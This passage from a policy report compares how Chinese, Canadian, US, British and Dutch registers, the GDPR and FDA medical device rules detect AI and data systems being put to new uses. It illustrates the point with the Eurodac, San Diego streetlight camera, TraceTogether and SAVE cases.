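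Regulators can warn a provider that misses the deadline and order it to correct the filing. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they must suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is far smaller than the millions of euros that a large company can face under the AI Act for breaching a provider's duties, so the suspension is probably the greater threat to a large platform. A provider that files false materials can also lose its filing.

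China's algorithm filing rule covers few of the cases in which a customer finds a new use for a product. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), the system records only the filer's own recommendation service and the algorithmic technology behind it. A benefits agency whose staff use an AI office assistant to judge claims does not provide an online information service by doing so, and would probably have nothing to file.

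The provisions cover generative algorithms, so the provider of a public chatbot that can influence opinion has the same 10 days. China has a separate filing for generative AI services under interim measures from 2023. Those measures refer to the algorithm provisions for filing and amending algorithm details, and they exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An employer that repurposes a chatbot internally therefore does not have to make either filing.

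### Canada's functionality and scope

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system and its likely effects, and publish the results before putting the system into production. The results determine which safeguards apply.

The directive's 2024 wording also requires departments to review and update the assessment on a schedule, "including when the functionality or scope of the automated decision system changes". Functionality covers technical changes, such as a new feature, and scope can cover a department's use of an unchanged system for more kinds of decision. Of the five update rules, this one comes closest to describing repurposing.

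The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system is significantly modified, to find out whether further requirements apply. The department may also have to revise its privacy and security assessments and its legal advice.

The directive covers a system only if it makes or supports administrative decisions, which are decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It would not normally cover a general assistant that summarises letters. It would apply once staff used the assistant to help decide claims, so a change of use alone can create the duty. But the department should have published its assessment before that point, which it can do only if somebody planned the change. Staff who start using a system in a new way without planning to will miss the deadline, as they would under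 the AI Act.

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive's rules to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Before that, a department could have switched a tool from use on the public to use on its own staff without a new assessment.

The schedule for updates is the weak point, because the directive does not set a specific number of days. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed requiring departments to approve each updated assessment as well. That would make a named official responsible for the new description, but it would not make anyone notice the change sooner.

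### The US inventories of uses

US federal agencies list their uses of AI once a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) confirmed this requirement in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must include planned, pilot, active and recently retired uses, and should list a use when in doubt.

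Each entry includes details such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and whether the use is high-impact, meaning it can seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that turns a letter-summarising assistant into a tool for judging claims should list the new use separately, even though the software is the same, because the scenario and the problem to solve are new.

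The first problem with the inventories is that they can be out of date. For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to report to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish by 28 January 2026. Between inventories, OMB requires them to update the public list only to record compliance with its rules for high-impact uses, though it encourages other updates. A use that begins in January can therefore go unlisted for about a year. But an agency that exempts a use from one of those rules must tell OMB within 30 days.

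OMB defines a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since stopped, and the agency must list it as retired in one more inventory. A use that starts and stops between two inventories never has to be listed. For example, staff might start screening applicants with an assistant in February and stop in October, before the next inventory.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and sorting incoming emails, because it considers a separate entry for every office product impracticable. An agency can report each use once for all its offices. High-impact uses still need their own entries, so a system that moves from summarising reports to judging claims should get one. If nobody adds it, the collective entry for summaries remains accurate, and a reader would have no reason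 to question it.

General-purpose assistants are most likely to fall into this gap, since nearly all their ordinary office uses are on the list of 20. The exception for high-impact uses protects the public only if someone in the agency recognises that the work has changed.

Comparing one year with the next can also be difficult. Each use has an identifier that agencies must not reuse but may remove from the public version. Without it, readers have to match entries by name and description, and both can change when the use changes.

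Agencies differ in how they keep old files. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page offers both the 2024 and 2025 lists, so a reader can compare them. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page dates its 2025 spreadsheet 4 May 2026 and lists 10 February as the first release date. The machine-readable copy is dated April, so the two files may not match.

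### The British and Dutch registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a government policy commitment. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* instructs organisations covered by the standard to publish a record, or show how they plan to, for tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact. Each record covers a tool, but whether a tool needs one depends on how it is used. If officials begin to rely on a summarising tool when they decide cases, it may need a record for the first time.

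Records have had to state a tool's purpose from the start. *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) requires the description to explain how and why an organisation uses the tool. This suits repurposing better than a vendor's description of what a product can do, because the record would become inaccurate if the organisation changed its use of the tool, even if the tool itself stayed the same.

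The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* includes advice on how and when to update a record. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* has optional fields for the dates of past updates and the date an organisation archived the record. Even a complete list of dates would not show whether the authority had rewritten the purpose or only corrected a telephone number.

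The Dutch Algorithm Register goes further than the UK standard in separating organisations that use the same system. Under the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation version of the register's publication standard, each entry covers one organisation. If five municipalities use the same parking scanner, they make five entries, each with its own process, legal basis and human checks. One municipality can then register a new use without changing the vendor's information or the other four entries.

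The separation is weaker within a single organisation. Each entry covers an algorithm, and its policy area field can hold more than one value, so a municipality could add a second use to an existing entry.

The wording of the purpose field is a larger problem. The field covers the purpose for which the organisation or its supplier developed the algorithm, and how citizens and businesses encounter it. If a municipality developed a model to plan home visits and now uses it to select people for fraud checks, the stated purpose could stay the same and still be accurate. The municipality would only have to update the description of how citizens encounter the algorithm, and perhaps the legal basis.

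The ministry explains that no field is truly mandatory, because the law does not require registration, but the website rejects entries without basic details such as a name, a short description and a status. If an organisation leaves the purpose field blank, the site displays a notice saying so.

### How complete the registers are

Audits of these registers mostly count missing entries and empty fields. They don't measure how often a listed purpose no longer matches actual use, so they give only indirect evidence about repurposing. Still, an organisation that has not listed its systems is unlikely to report changes to them.

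The Netherlands has the best-known early count. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. About 22 of these (5%) were in the Algorithm Register. That figure is now out of date, and it overstates the failure to register systems because, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* summary points out, not every system had to be in the register. Of the 433, 167 were still experimental. But the organisations supplied the total themselves, so any systems they overlooked would be missing from both counts.

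The Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. They can underrate the risk when a system's use changes as well as when they first register it.

The Dutch data protection authority checked the country's algorithm register, which then listed about 1,000 algorithms. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. The authority called for a legal duty to register.

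The government declined for the time being. In a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the state secretary for the interior argued that better audit standards and existing agreements would improve registration. The state secretary also asked the government's audit service to check the entries for quality and completeness and noted that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

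The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Amsterdam had 69 and Utrecht 45. Gouda, Roermond and Venray had not joined, while Alkmaar and Maastricht had joined but published nothing. The dashboard doesn't show whether a municipality has no algorithms or has not registered them, but a city the size of Maastricht seems unlikely to have none.

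There is less evidence from the UK. In the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the responsible team still aimed to finish publishing records in the coming year and planned to assess whether the existing records achieve their original purpose.

US agencies have a legal duty to report their AI uses, but their inventories still have large gaps, which weakens the case that a duty alone would fix the Dutch register. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for the 2022 financial year, and that 15 of those 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

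Government Executive (2026) reports that 56 agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The 2024 totals probably differ because agencies added to that inventory after its first release. The growth reflects both new uses and better reporting. About 9% of the 2025 entries were retired uses, and the totals exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

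A later GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined only the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Auditors compared its internal and public inventories with legal requirements and guidance, and interviewed officials. The IRS had 126 active entries in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. More than a quarter did not explain how the use would benefit the agency, one of the fields that would help a reader detect a change of purpose.

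The auditors also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools, which officials said contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. GAO recommended that the IRS clarify to staff that contracted and sensitive law enforcement tools belong in the inventory, and identify all its existing contracts involving AI. The public could not see 65 of the 126 entries, because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

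The Small Business Administration did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026, although the requirements date from 2020. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials could not establish why, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation.

*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general found the list still omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

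The agency signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it announced that it was expanding its work with the company. If this is the missing pilot, the agency signed the contract after the December reporting deadline and may have been able to wait until the next yearly inventory to report it. By then, a small trial could already have become a routine part of loan investigations.

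## How government data systems acquired new uses

Several government data systems have taken on new uses in well-documented ways. These cases show who decides on a new use, when the public learns of it and what happens afterwards.

### Function creep and open expansion

People in many fields talk about function creep without defining it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), a law article, defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable. On this definition, growth alone is not function creep, since a database that gains a million records still does the same job. The change has to make the system different in kind without people noticing at the time. Koops calls the change contestable because each step looks like more of the same, so the debate that a new kind of system deserves never takes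 place. Someone who complains of function creep is asking for that debate.

Expanding a database's use openly is different from letting it expand unnoticed. If a parliament debates a new use and passes a law to allow it, people can see the change, even if many dislike it. The distinction is less clear when a parliament approves several modest extensions over twenty years, because people can see each one but may not notice the total change.

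An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, criticizes definitions like this one for treating creep as an exception. It argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so creep is normal, for both political and technical reasons. Rules mainly need a way to detect creep if it is an exception, but if it is normal, whoever approves a system should ask at the start what else an agency could do with it.

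### Legal checks on reusing data

In the European Union, the main check is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not further process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies safeguards.

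Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility. An organisation that wants to reuse data without the person's consent, and without a law that permits the reuse, must consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, with extra care for sensitive kinds such as health data;
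- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonyms.

Suppose a council wants to search its housing-benefit records for tenants who may be subletting. Both purposes concern housing, but claimants had to disclose details of their income and household to get the benefit, and the search could lead to eviction. The council would struggle to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It could still go ahead if a national law allowed the search and was a necessary and proportionate way to protect an aim the GDPR recognises, such as preventing crime. Article 13(3) requires an organisation to tell people about a new purpose before reusing data it collected from them.

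These rules cover changes in the purpose of data, so they miss some repurposing of AI systems. For example, council staff might use a general assistant to summarise claimants' letters and later start asking it who qualifies for housing benefit. This greatly changes the system's purpose. But the council collected the letters to decide those claims, so the purpose of the data hardly changes and the compatibility test probably would not stop the council. Other parts of the GDPR may still apply, including the duty to assess risky processing in advance and the limits on fully automated decisions.

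The United States relies more on notice. In the federal court ruling *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) explains how the Privacy Act of 1974 works. A federal agency may not disclose a person's records, even to another agency, except in limited circumstances. One exception is a "routine use", which the act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish a notice for each system of records, listing every routine use with its purpose and the kinds of users. At least 30 days before a new use, it must publish another notice and take public comments, and it must also inform Congress. Since 1988, agencies have also needed a written agreement before they match records by computer with other agencies or with states.

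Together the notices form a register of databases and their uses. An agency must announce a new use for personal records in advance, whereas Chinese providers can update their algorithm filings, and US agencies their AI inventories, after a change. The weakness is that the agency writes the notice itself and makes the first judgement about whether the new use is compatible with the old one, without needing outside approval. In practice, the main way to challenge the result is a lawsuit.

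### Eurodac: from asylum claims to police searches

The EU created Eurodac by regulation in 2000 and started running it in January 2003. The database held the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 or over and of people caught crossing the EU's external borders irregularly. A country could compare fingerprints to find out whether someone had already applied for asylum elsewhere, which helped settle which country had to deal with the claim. The regulation allowed no other use of the data in the central system.

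Eurodac acquired a new use, criminal investigation, when national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, gained the right to compare fingerprints, including those from crime scenes, with the ones it held in cases of terrorism and other serious crimes.

EU legislators made this decision over several years. The European Commission proposed police access in 2009, but the proposal lapsed when the Lisbon Treaty changed how the EU makes law. The Commission left police access out of a 2010 version and restored it in 2012. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the new regulation in June 2013, and it applied from July 2015.

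The EU published the law letting police search Eurodac two years before it took effect. Its data protection supervisor had publicly objected to both the 2009 and the 2012 proposals, arguing that the Commission had not shown why police needed the data and that the plan risked stigmatising asylum seekers. The advance notice did little to help people whose fingerprints were already in the system. These people had no real choice about giving their fingerprints, and the law at the time ruled out police searches. Eurodac had also blocked the records of people who received refugee status. The new rules unblocked these records and let police search each one for three years after the person had received protection.

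The case for police access had some merit. A fingerprint from a murder scene may belong to the victim, or to someone who is in no criminal database. Legislators attached conditions to this access. Police must first search their national fingerprint databases and certain shared EU systems, they need reasonable grounds to think that Eurodac will substantially help in a specific case, and a separate authority must verify each request.

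A 2024 regulation further expanded Eurodac's uses. It added facial images, lowered the minimum age to six and made the control of irregular migration one of the database's purposes, starting on 12 June 2026. Each expansion went through the normal legislative process, so by Koops's definition this is closer to open expansion than to creep. Yet the Eurodac of 2026 is much broader than the database legislators approved in 2000, and they never had to decide whether to build all of it at once.

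### San Diego's streetlights: from traffic data to police video

In December 2016, San Diego's city council approved a roughly $30 million project to replace streetlights with LED lamps and fit some 3,200 of them with sensors. City staff presented it mainly as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The sensors included cameras. The manufacturer, General Electric, advertised crime detection as a possible benefit, but the council did not set rules for police use.

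In August 2018, police investigating a killing noticed a camera on a streetlight near the scene and obtained its video. They then began requesting footage in other cases. The police department seems to have made this decision on its own, without a council vote. The city had no register for recording the new use and did not notify residents beforehand.

Residents learned of the practice in 2019, when police began discussing it publicly. Several council members said they had not understood what they approved in 2016. By 2020, police had used the footage in several hundred investigations, including some that arose from that summer's protests over the killing of George Floyd. The mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had rules for them. In 2022 the council adopted an ordinance that requires it to approve surveillance technology and a policy for its use, after review by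 a new privacy board. In 2023 the council approved up to 500 streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, this time openly for police use.

The police had understandable reasons for using the footage. The cameras recorded the street anyway and overwrote the video after a few days. A detective who ignored footage of a killing would have found that hard to justify to the victim's family. Police also said that they did not watch live video and asked for recordings only after serious incidents. But the department had set these limits itself and could have relaxed them as quietly as it had started using the cameras.

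### TraceTogether: from contact tracing to criminal investigation

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. The phone app, and later a small token, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices and stored records of these encounters for 25 days. Users who tested positive uploaded their records to the health authorities. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing, and Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, repeated this promise in public.

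Singapore's police could use data from TraceTogether, the country's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, for criminal investigations, despite a government promise that the data would be used only for contact tracing. No official needed to decide to allow this, because the Criminal Procedure Code had let police order people and organisations to hand over data since before the app's launch. The country's general data protection law did not prevent this because it does not cover public agencies. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who gave the assurances, later said that he had not had the code in mind at the time.

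On 4 January 2021, the public learned from a minister's answer in parliament that Singapore's police could obtain data from TraceTogether, the Covid-19 contact-tracing system, for criminal investigations. The government changed the privacy statement on TraceTogether's website the same day. Police had already used this power once, in a murder investigation. By then, more than 4 million people, over three-quarters of residents, had the app or a token.

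The government responded with legislation within a month, arguing that police should be able to use the data when lives were at stake, for example in a kidnapping or a terrorist attack. The law that parliament passed in February 2021 limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made any other use outside contact tracing an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The law confirmed the new use but also narrowed it, since the criminal code had set no such limits. When the government closed the programme in 2023, it said it had deleted the data except for the records in the murder case.

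TraceTogether depended on people's willingness to carry it, so the broken assurance was more serious than a single use of the data might seem. Anyone who had avoided the app for fear of the police would have had good reason to.

### SAVE: from benefit claims to voter rolls

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, or SAVE, to check immigration status. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Congress created SAVE in 1986 so agencies could verify the status of noncitizens applying for certain public benefits. For nearly four decades, it mainly searched the department's own immigration records. An agency asked about one person at a time, usually with an identifier such as an alien registration number, and then made its own decision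 on the benefit. Most citizens born in the US were not in those records, so SAVE ordinarily could not verify them. Some states also used it to help maintain their voter rolls, within the same limits.

In March 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling DHS to give state and local election officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) to make its databases available. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. The main changes were that SAVE could now search by Social Security number, draw on SSA records and so cover citizens born in the country, and accept a file listing many people at once. Swenson (2026), writing for the Associated Press, also reports that the government made SAVE free for election officials.

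Sooknanan describes how a bulk check works. A state official uploads a spreadsheet of voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE passes the data to the SSA, which reports whether each item matches its records and returns a citizenship code. If the official supplied only the last four digits and the SSA finds a match, it sends DHS the full number. If a voter has an immigration identifier and a possible noncitizen status, SAVE then searches other federal databases. The official sees an answer such as "U.S. Citizen" or a request for more information. Under DHS's standard agreement, officials are supposed to contact the voter for proof if SAVE does not confirm citizenship.

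The president and the two agencies made the decision without a new law from Congress. They announced the launch but did not first publish the updated notice that the Privacy Act requires. DHS knew the procedure, since it had published six notices for the system between 2007 and 2020, and the one in force at the launch dated from May 2020. Its internal privacy reviews of July and September 2025 described the changed system as "not in compliance". DHS published a new notice on 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and the SSA followed on 12 November. By then several organisations had sued. Both notices invited comments but put the modified system into effect at once, although the new routine uses had to wait 30 days.

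#### Records that were accurate for another purpose

The main practical problem was that the SSA's citizenship data could be out of date. People who get a Social Security number as immigrants and later become citizens don't have to tell the SSA until they need a new card or claim a benefit. An outdated entry often makes no difference to the SSA's own work. The agency cautioned that the information was accurate for its own program purposes but might not be current for other uses. DHS also warned internally that gaps in the data could produce incomplete or false results.

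Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS voter purge database, for now* reports that officials had checked more than 67 million registered voters by June 2026. It adds that SAVE flagged thousands as possible noncitizens, many of whom turned out to be eligible citizens. The site's founder is a lawyer for the Democratic Party, and its count doesn't establish an error rate. The court record does confirm that such mistakes occurred. In Texas, officials demanded proof of citizenship from citizens whom federal records had misclassified, and in some cases cancelled their registrations. NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026) describes one of them, a man named Nel, who lost his registration when he did not answer a letter in time. He got back on the rolls after showing county officials a renewed passport, and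 voted in the spring primary.

Someone wrongly flagged by SAVE can usually correct the mistake, as Nel did, but only after learning of it and finding the necessary documents. Benefits applicants have a reason to answer a query about their status because they are waiting for a decision, while registered voters are not waiting for anything and may not open the letter.

#### The litigation

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and a privacy group sued in September 2025. In November, the district court refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By summer 2026, states had run their voter rolls through it and some of the League's members had lost their registrations. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sooknanan set aside the modified system and both notices, finding that DHS and the SSA had violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rules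 and the Privacy Act, including its notice requirements, and had acted arbitrarily.

The government's central defence is a 1996 law that requires the immigration authorities to answer state and local inquiries about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The State of Texas (2026), which joined the case on the government's side, argued that this law authorises and requires DHS to respond for any lawful purpose. On this view, checking voters is not a new purpose, and the 2025 changes only made it easier to do what the law already required.

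On 4 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel refused to let the government keep using the modified system during its appeal. They reasoned that a general duty to answer questions does not permit an agency to disclose records that another law keeps confidential. They also noted that Congress had expressly allowed Social Security number matching for checks on employees in the same 1996 legislation, but had not done so here. The government raised many of its other arguments too late, after it had lost in the district court.

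Three weeks later the Supreme Court sided with the government for now. According to *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules* (Lotz, 2026), the majority said that the federal government must respond to election officials and that the block kept it from using the program it considered best suited to the task. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and two colleagues dissented. She noted that most states may not systematically remove voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so the government would lose little by waiting, and thought that burdening even a few lawful voters was the greater harm.

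The Supreme Court's order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) suspends the June ruling until the appeal is over and the justices have dealt with any later request to hear the case. The appeal appears to have been still undecided at the end of November, so states can still use the modified system. In a separate case in a Florida court, several states had reached a settlement with DHS that entitles them to the new search functions. In July that court ordered DHS to restore the functions, and an appeal against that order is also pending.

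Courts have not settled whether a late notice is enough to undo a new use. The appeals panel focused on the Social Security Act, and by Lotz's account the majority's reasons concern the duty to answer states. If the government eventually wins on those grounds, agencies may conclude that missing a notice has little consequence for them. A ruling for the League that relied only on the confidentiality of Social Security numbers would not settle the question either.

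The government's reasons for the change deserve some weight. States have to keep accurate voter rolls, and the old system was of little use for that because election offices rarely hold a voter's immigration number. Swenson notes that several secretaries of state told reporters the overhaul made SAVE more valuable as one of several tools. The Department of Homeland Security's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), which Law&Crime quotes, describes a system that handled millions of requests a week, for purposes well beyond voter rolls. None of this explains why the agencies could not have published the notice in April 2025. A 30-day comment period would have given people a chance to ask about naturalised citizens with outdated records.

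### Code, notice and later approval

| | Did the software change? | When did the public get notice? | Did the law later approve the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | Police gained a search channel, but the fingerprint matching stayed the same | Two years before the new use | The law came first, and a 2024 regulation went further |
| San Diego | No | Months after police began using the video | Yes, with a 2022 ordinance and a 2023 vote for a new police network |
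| TraceTogether | No | After police had used the data once | Yes, for seven categories of serious crime |
| SAVE | Yes, with new data, new search terms and bulk checks | A public launch, but the legal notice came five months later | Undecided, with the system in use during the appeal |

In San Diego and Singapore, someone with the authority to ask for the data could put it to a new use without any change to the cameras or the app. A rule triggered by changes to software, as the AI Act's test for substantial modification is on a literal reading, would not have applied in either place. SAVE's developers, by contrast, connected two agencies' databases and rebuilt the search, so DHS could hardly have overlooked the change, and it recorded the problem in its own privacy reviews while the system was running. Detecting a change is therefore only part of the difficulty, because an agency under orders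 to move quickly may recognise a new use and still postpone the paperwork.

The best explanation for the timing of the notice is whether officials needed someone else's permission. Police could not search Eurodac until legislators changed a regulation that forbade it, so the debate had to come first. San Diego's police already had access in practice, Singapore's police had a general legal power, and DHS believed an existing statute covered its new use. In those three cases, public debate began only after the new use had started, when the authorities could cite solved crimes or millions of completed checks as reasons to continue.

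Debate after the new uses had begun still narrowed the powers of Singapore's police and gave San Diego's council a vote it had not had before. Neither place ended the new use entirely. That may be the right result, since a blanket ban on reuse would push governments to collect the same information again, at greater cost and with more copies to protect. But officials who expect to get approval afterwards have less reason to seek it in advance.

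These cases probably also make governments look more open than they are. Each one is known because legislators published it, a member of parliament asked about it, police spoke about it or someone sued. A benefits office that quietly began using an old database for a new kind of decision would not appear in the table if its claimants never found out why it had refused them.

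## How medical device rules handle planned and unplanned change

In the government cases, the outcome depended on whether officials needed someone else's permission to use a system in a new way. Under medical device law, a manufacturer needs permission to sell a device for a new purpose, but a doctor usually doesn't need permission to use it for one. In the United States, manufacturers can also get advance permission for a list of technical changes, which is the closest thing in current law to a licence for a product that keeps changing.

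### How US law fixes a device's intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions set by Congress. The intended use determines both whether the FDA regulates the software and what the maker has to prove.

21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the device's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertising and statements, and from the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution. This is broader than the AI Act's definition, which relies on the provider's own documents and statements. For example, a company that sells software built to measure tumours would struggle to avoid FDA regulation by calling it a drawing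 program.

The regulation also covers distributors and sellers. If one of them intends a device for a different use than the manufacturer did, it must supply labelling for the new use.

A company's knowledge of how customers use its device counts for less in determining intended use. Until 2021, the FDA's regulation required a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use to provide labelling for it. The FDA removed that requirement in a 2021 rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"*. Under the current text, the maker of an authorised device is not treated as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way.

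### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need full approval, and their makers must apply again for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

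FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* gives examples of changes that may need a new submission, including adding a patient population, moving a device from professional to home use, and selling a prescription device over the counter. None of these requires a change to the software. The maker first decides for itself whether a new submission is needed and records its reasons, much as a provider does under the AI Act.

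A maker that misjudges a change can face enforcement. The law firm AGG (2022) describes a company that changed its device and promoted it for an unapproved use. The FDA found the product misbranded because the company had not filed a new 510(k), and adulterated because it had no approval for the advertised use.

A device's purpose can still drift through FDA clearance, since each 510(k) compares a device with an earlier one that may itself have been compared with another. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. The FDA reviewed every device, but compared each with the one before it rather than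 with the first in the chain.

### The predetermined change control plan

Retraining a model can affect its performance enough to require a new 510(k). A company that wants to retrain twice a year would have to make two submissions a year, and might prefer to leave an ageing model alone. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to deal with this. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes in it without another submission.

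The FDA accepted such plans before the law included them. One of the earliest, in February 2020, was for software that guides users in taking heart ultrasound images.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, how it will affect performance, and how often updates will come. It also states whether software or people will carry out the changes, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or some hospitals will get their own version.
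- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The tests need pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA recommends that a maker's change plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Broad wording helps a maker less than it does under the AI Act, because an FDA reviewer reads the plan and can refuse it. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

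FDA's current final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August 2025. It consists of recommendations, so a company can propose another approach. The main limit on purpose is firmer because section 515C requires changes to keep the device within its intended use. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the reissued text also generally keeps plans within the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for.

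The same approach is spreading to other devices and countries. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a separate guidance that the agency hoped to finalise, on plans for all medical devices, with or without AI. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators agreed on common principles for such plans in August 2026.

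### One device and three changes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays of hospital patients for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its authorised plan allows the maker to retrain the model on new images to catch more misplaced tubes, and to make the software work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version catches 90% of misplaced tubes. The plan lets the maker release a retrained version only if the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate lies entirely above 90%. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* images of misplaced tubes, the lower end of that interval is roughly:

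lower end = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the new version catches 558 of 600 misplaced tubes, its rate is 93% and the lower end of the confidence interval is about 91%, so the maker can release it without asking the FDA. If it catches 186 of 200, the rate is also 93%, but the lower end is about 89.5%. The maker then can't release it under the plan, because the test was too small to show an improvement. Lowering the pass mark afterwards would depart from the plan.

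A plan can cover better results for patients the tool is already authorised for, but not the addition of new patient groups. Suppose the FDA authorised the tool for adults and children, although the maker had few images of children. The plan could include retraining to improve results for children, since they are already among the intended patients. The FDA gives a similar example of ventilator software retrained for patients with a particular condition. If the plan didn't mention children, a maker that wanted to advertise better results for them would probably need a new submission, as in the FDA's example of a shoulder ultrasound tool. If the tool was authorised only for adults, adding children would require a new submission because they are outside the intended use population.

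Detecting a new disease is clearly outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the maker uses the same image database to train the software to spot pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new submission because nobody has reviewed how a radiologist would use an alert for collapsed lungs, or what would happen if the software missed one.

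New abilities can also appear by accident. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. The company would need a new submission before adding prediction to the device's indications.

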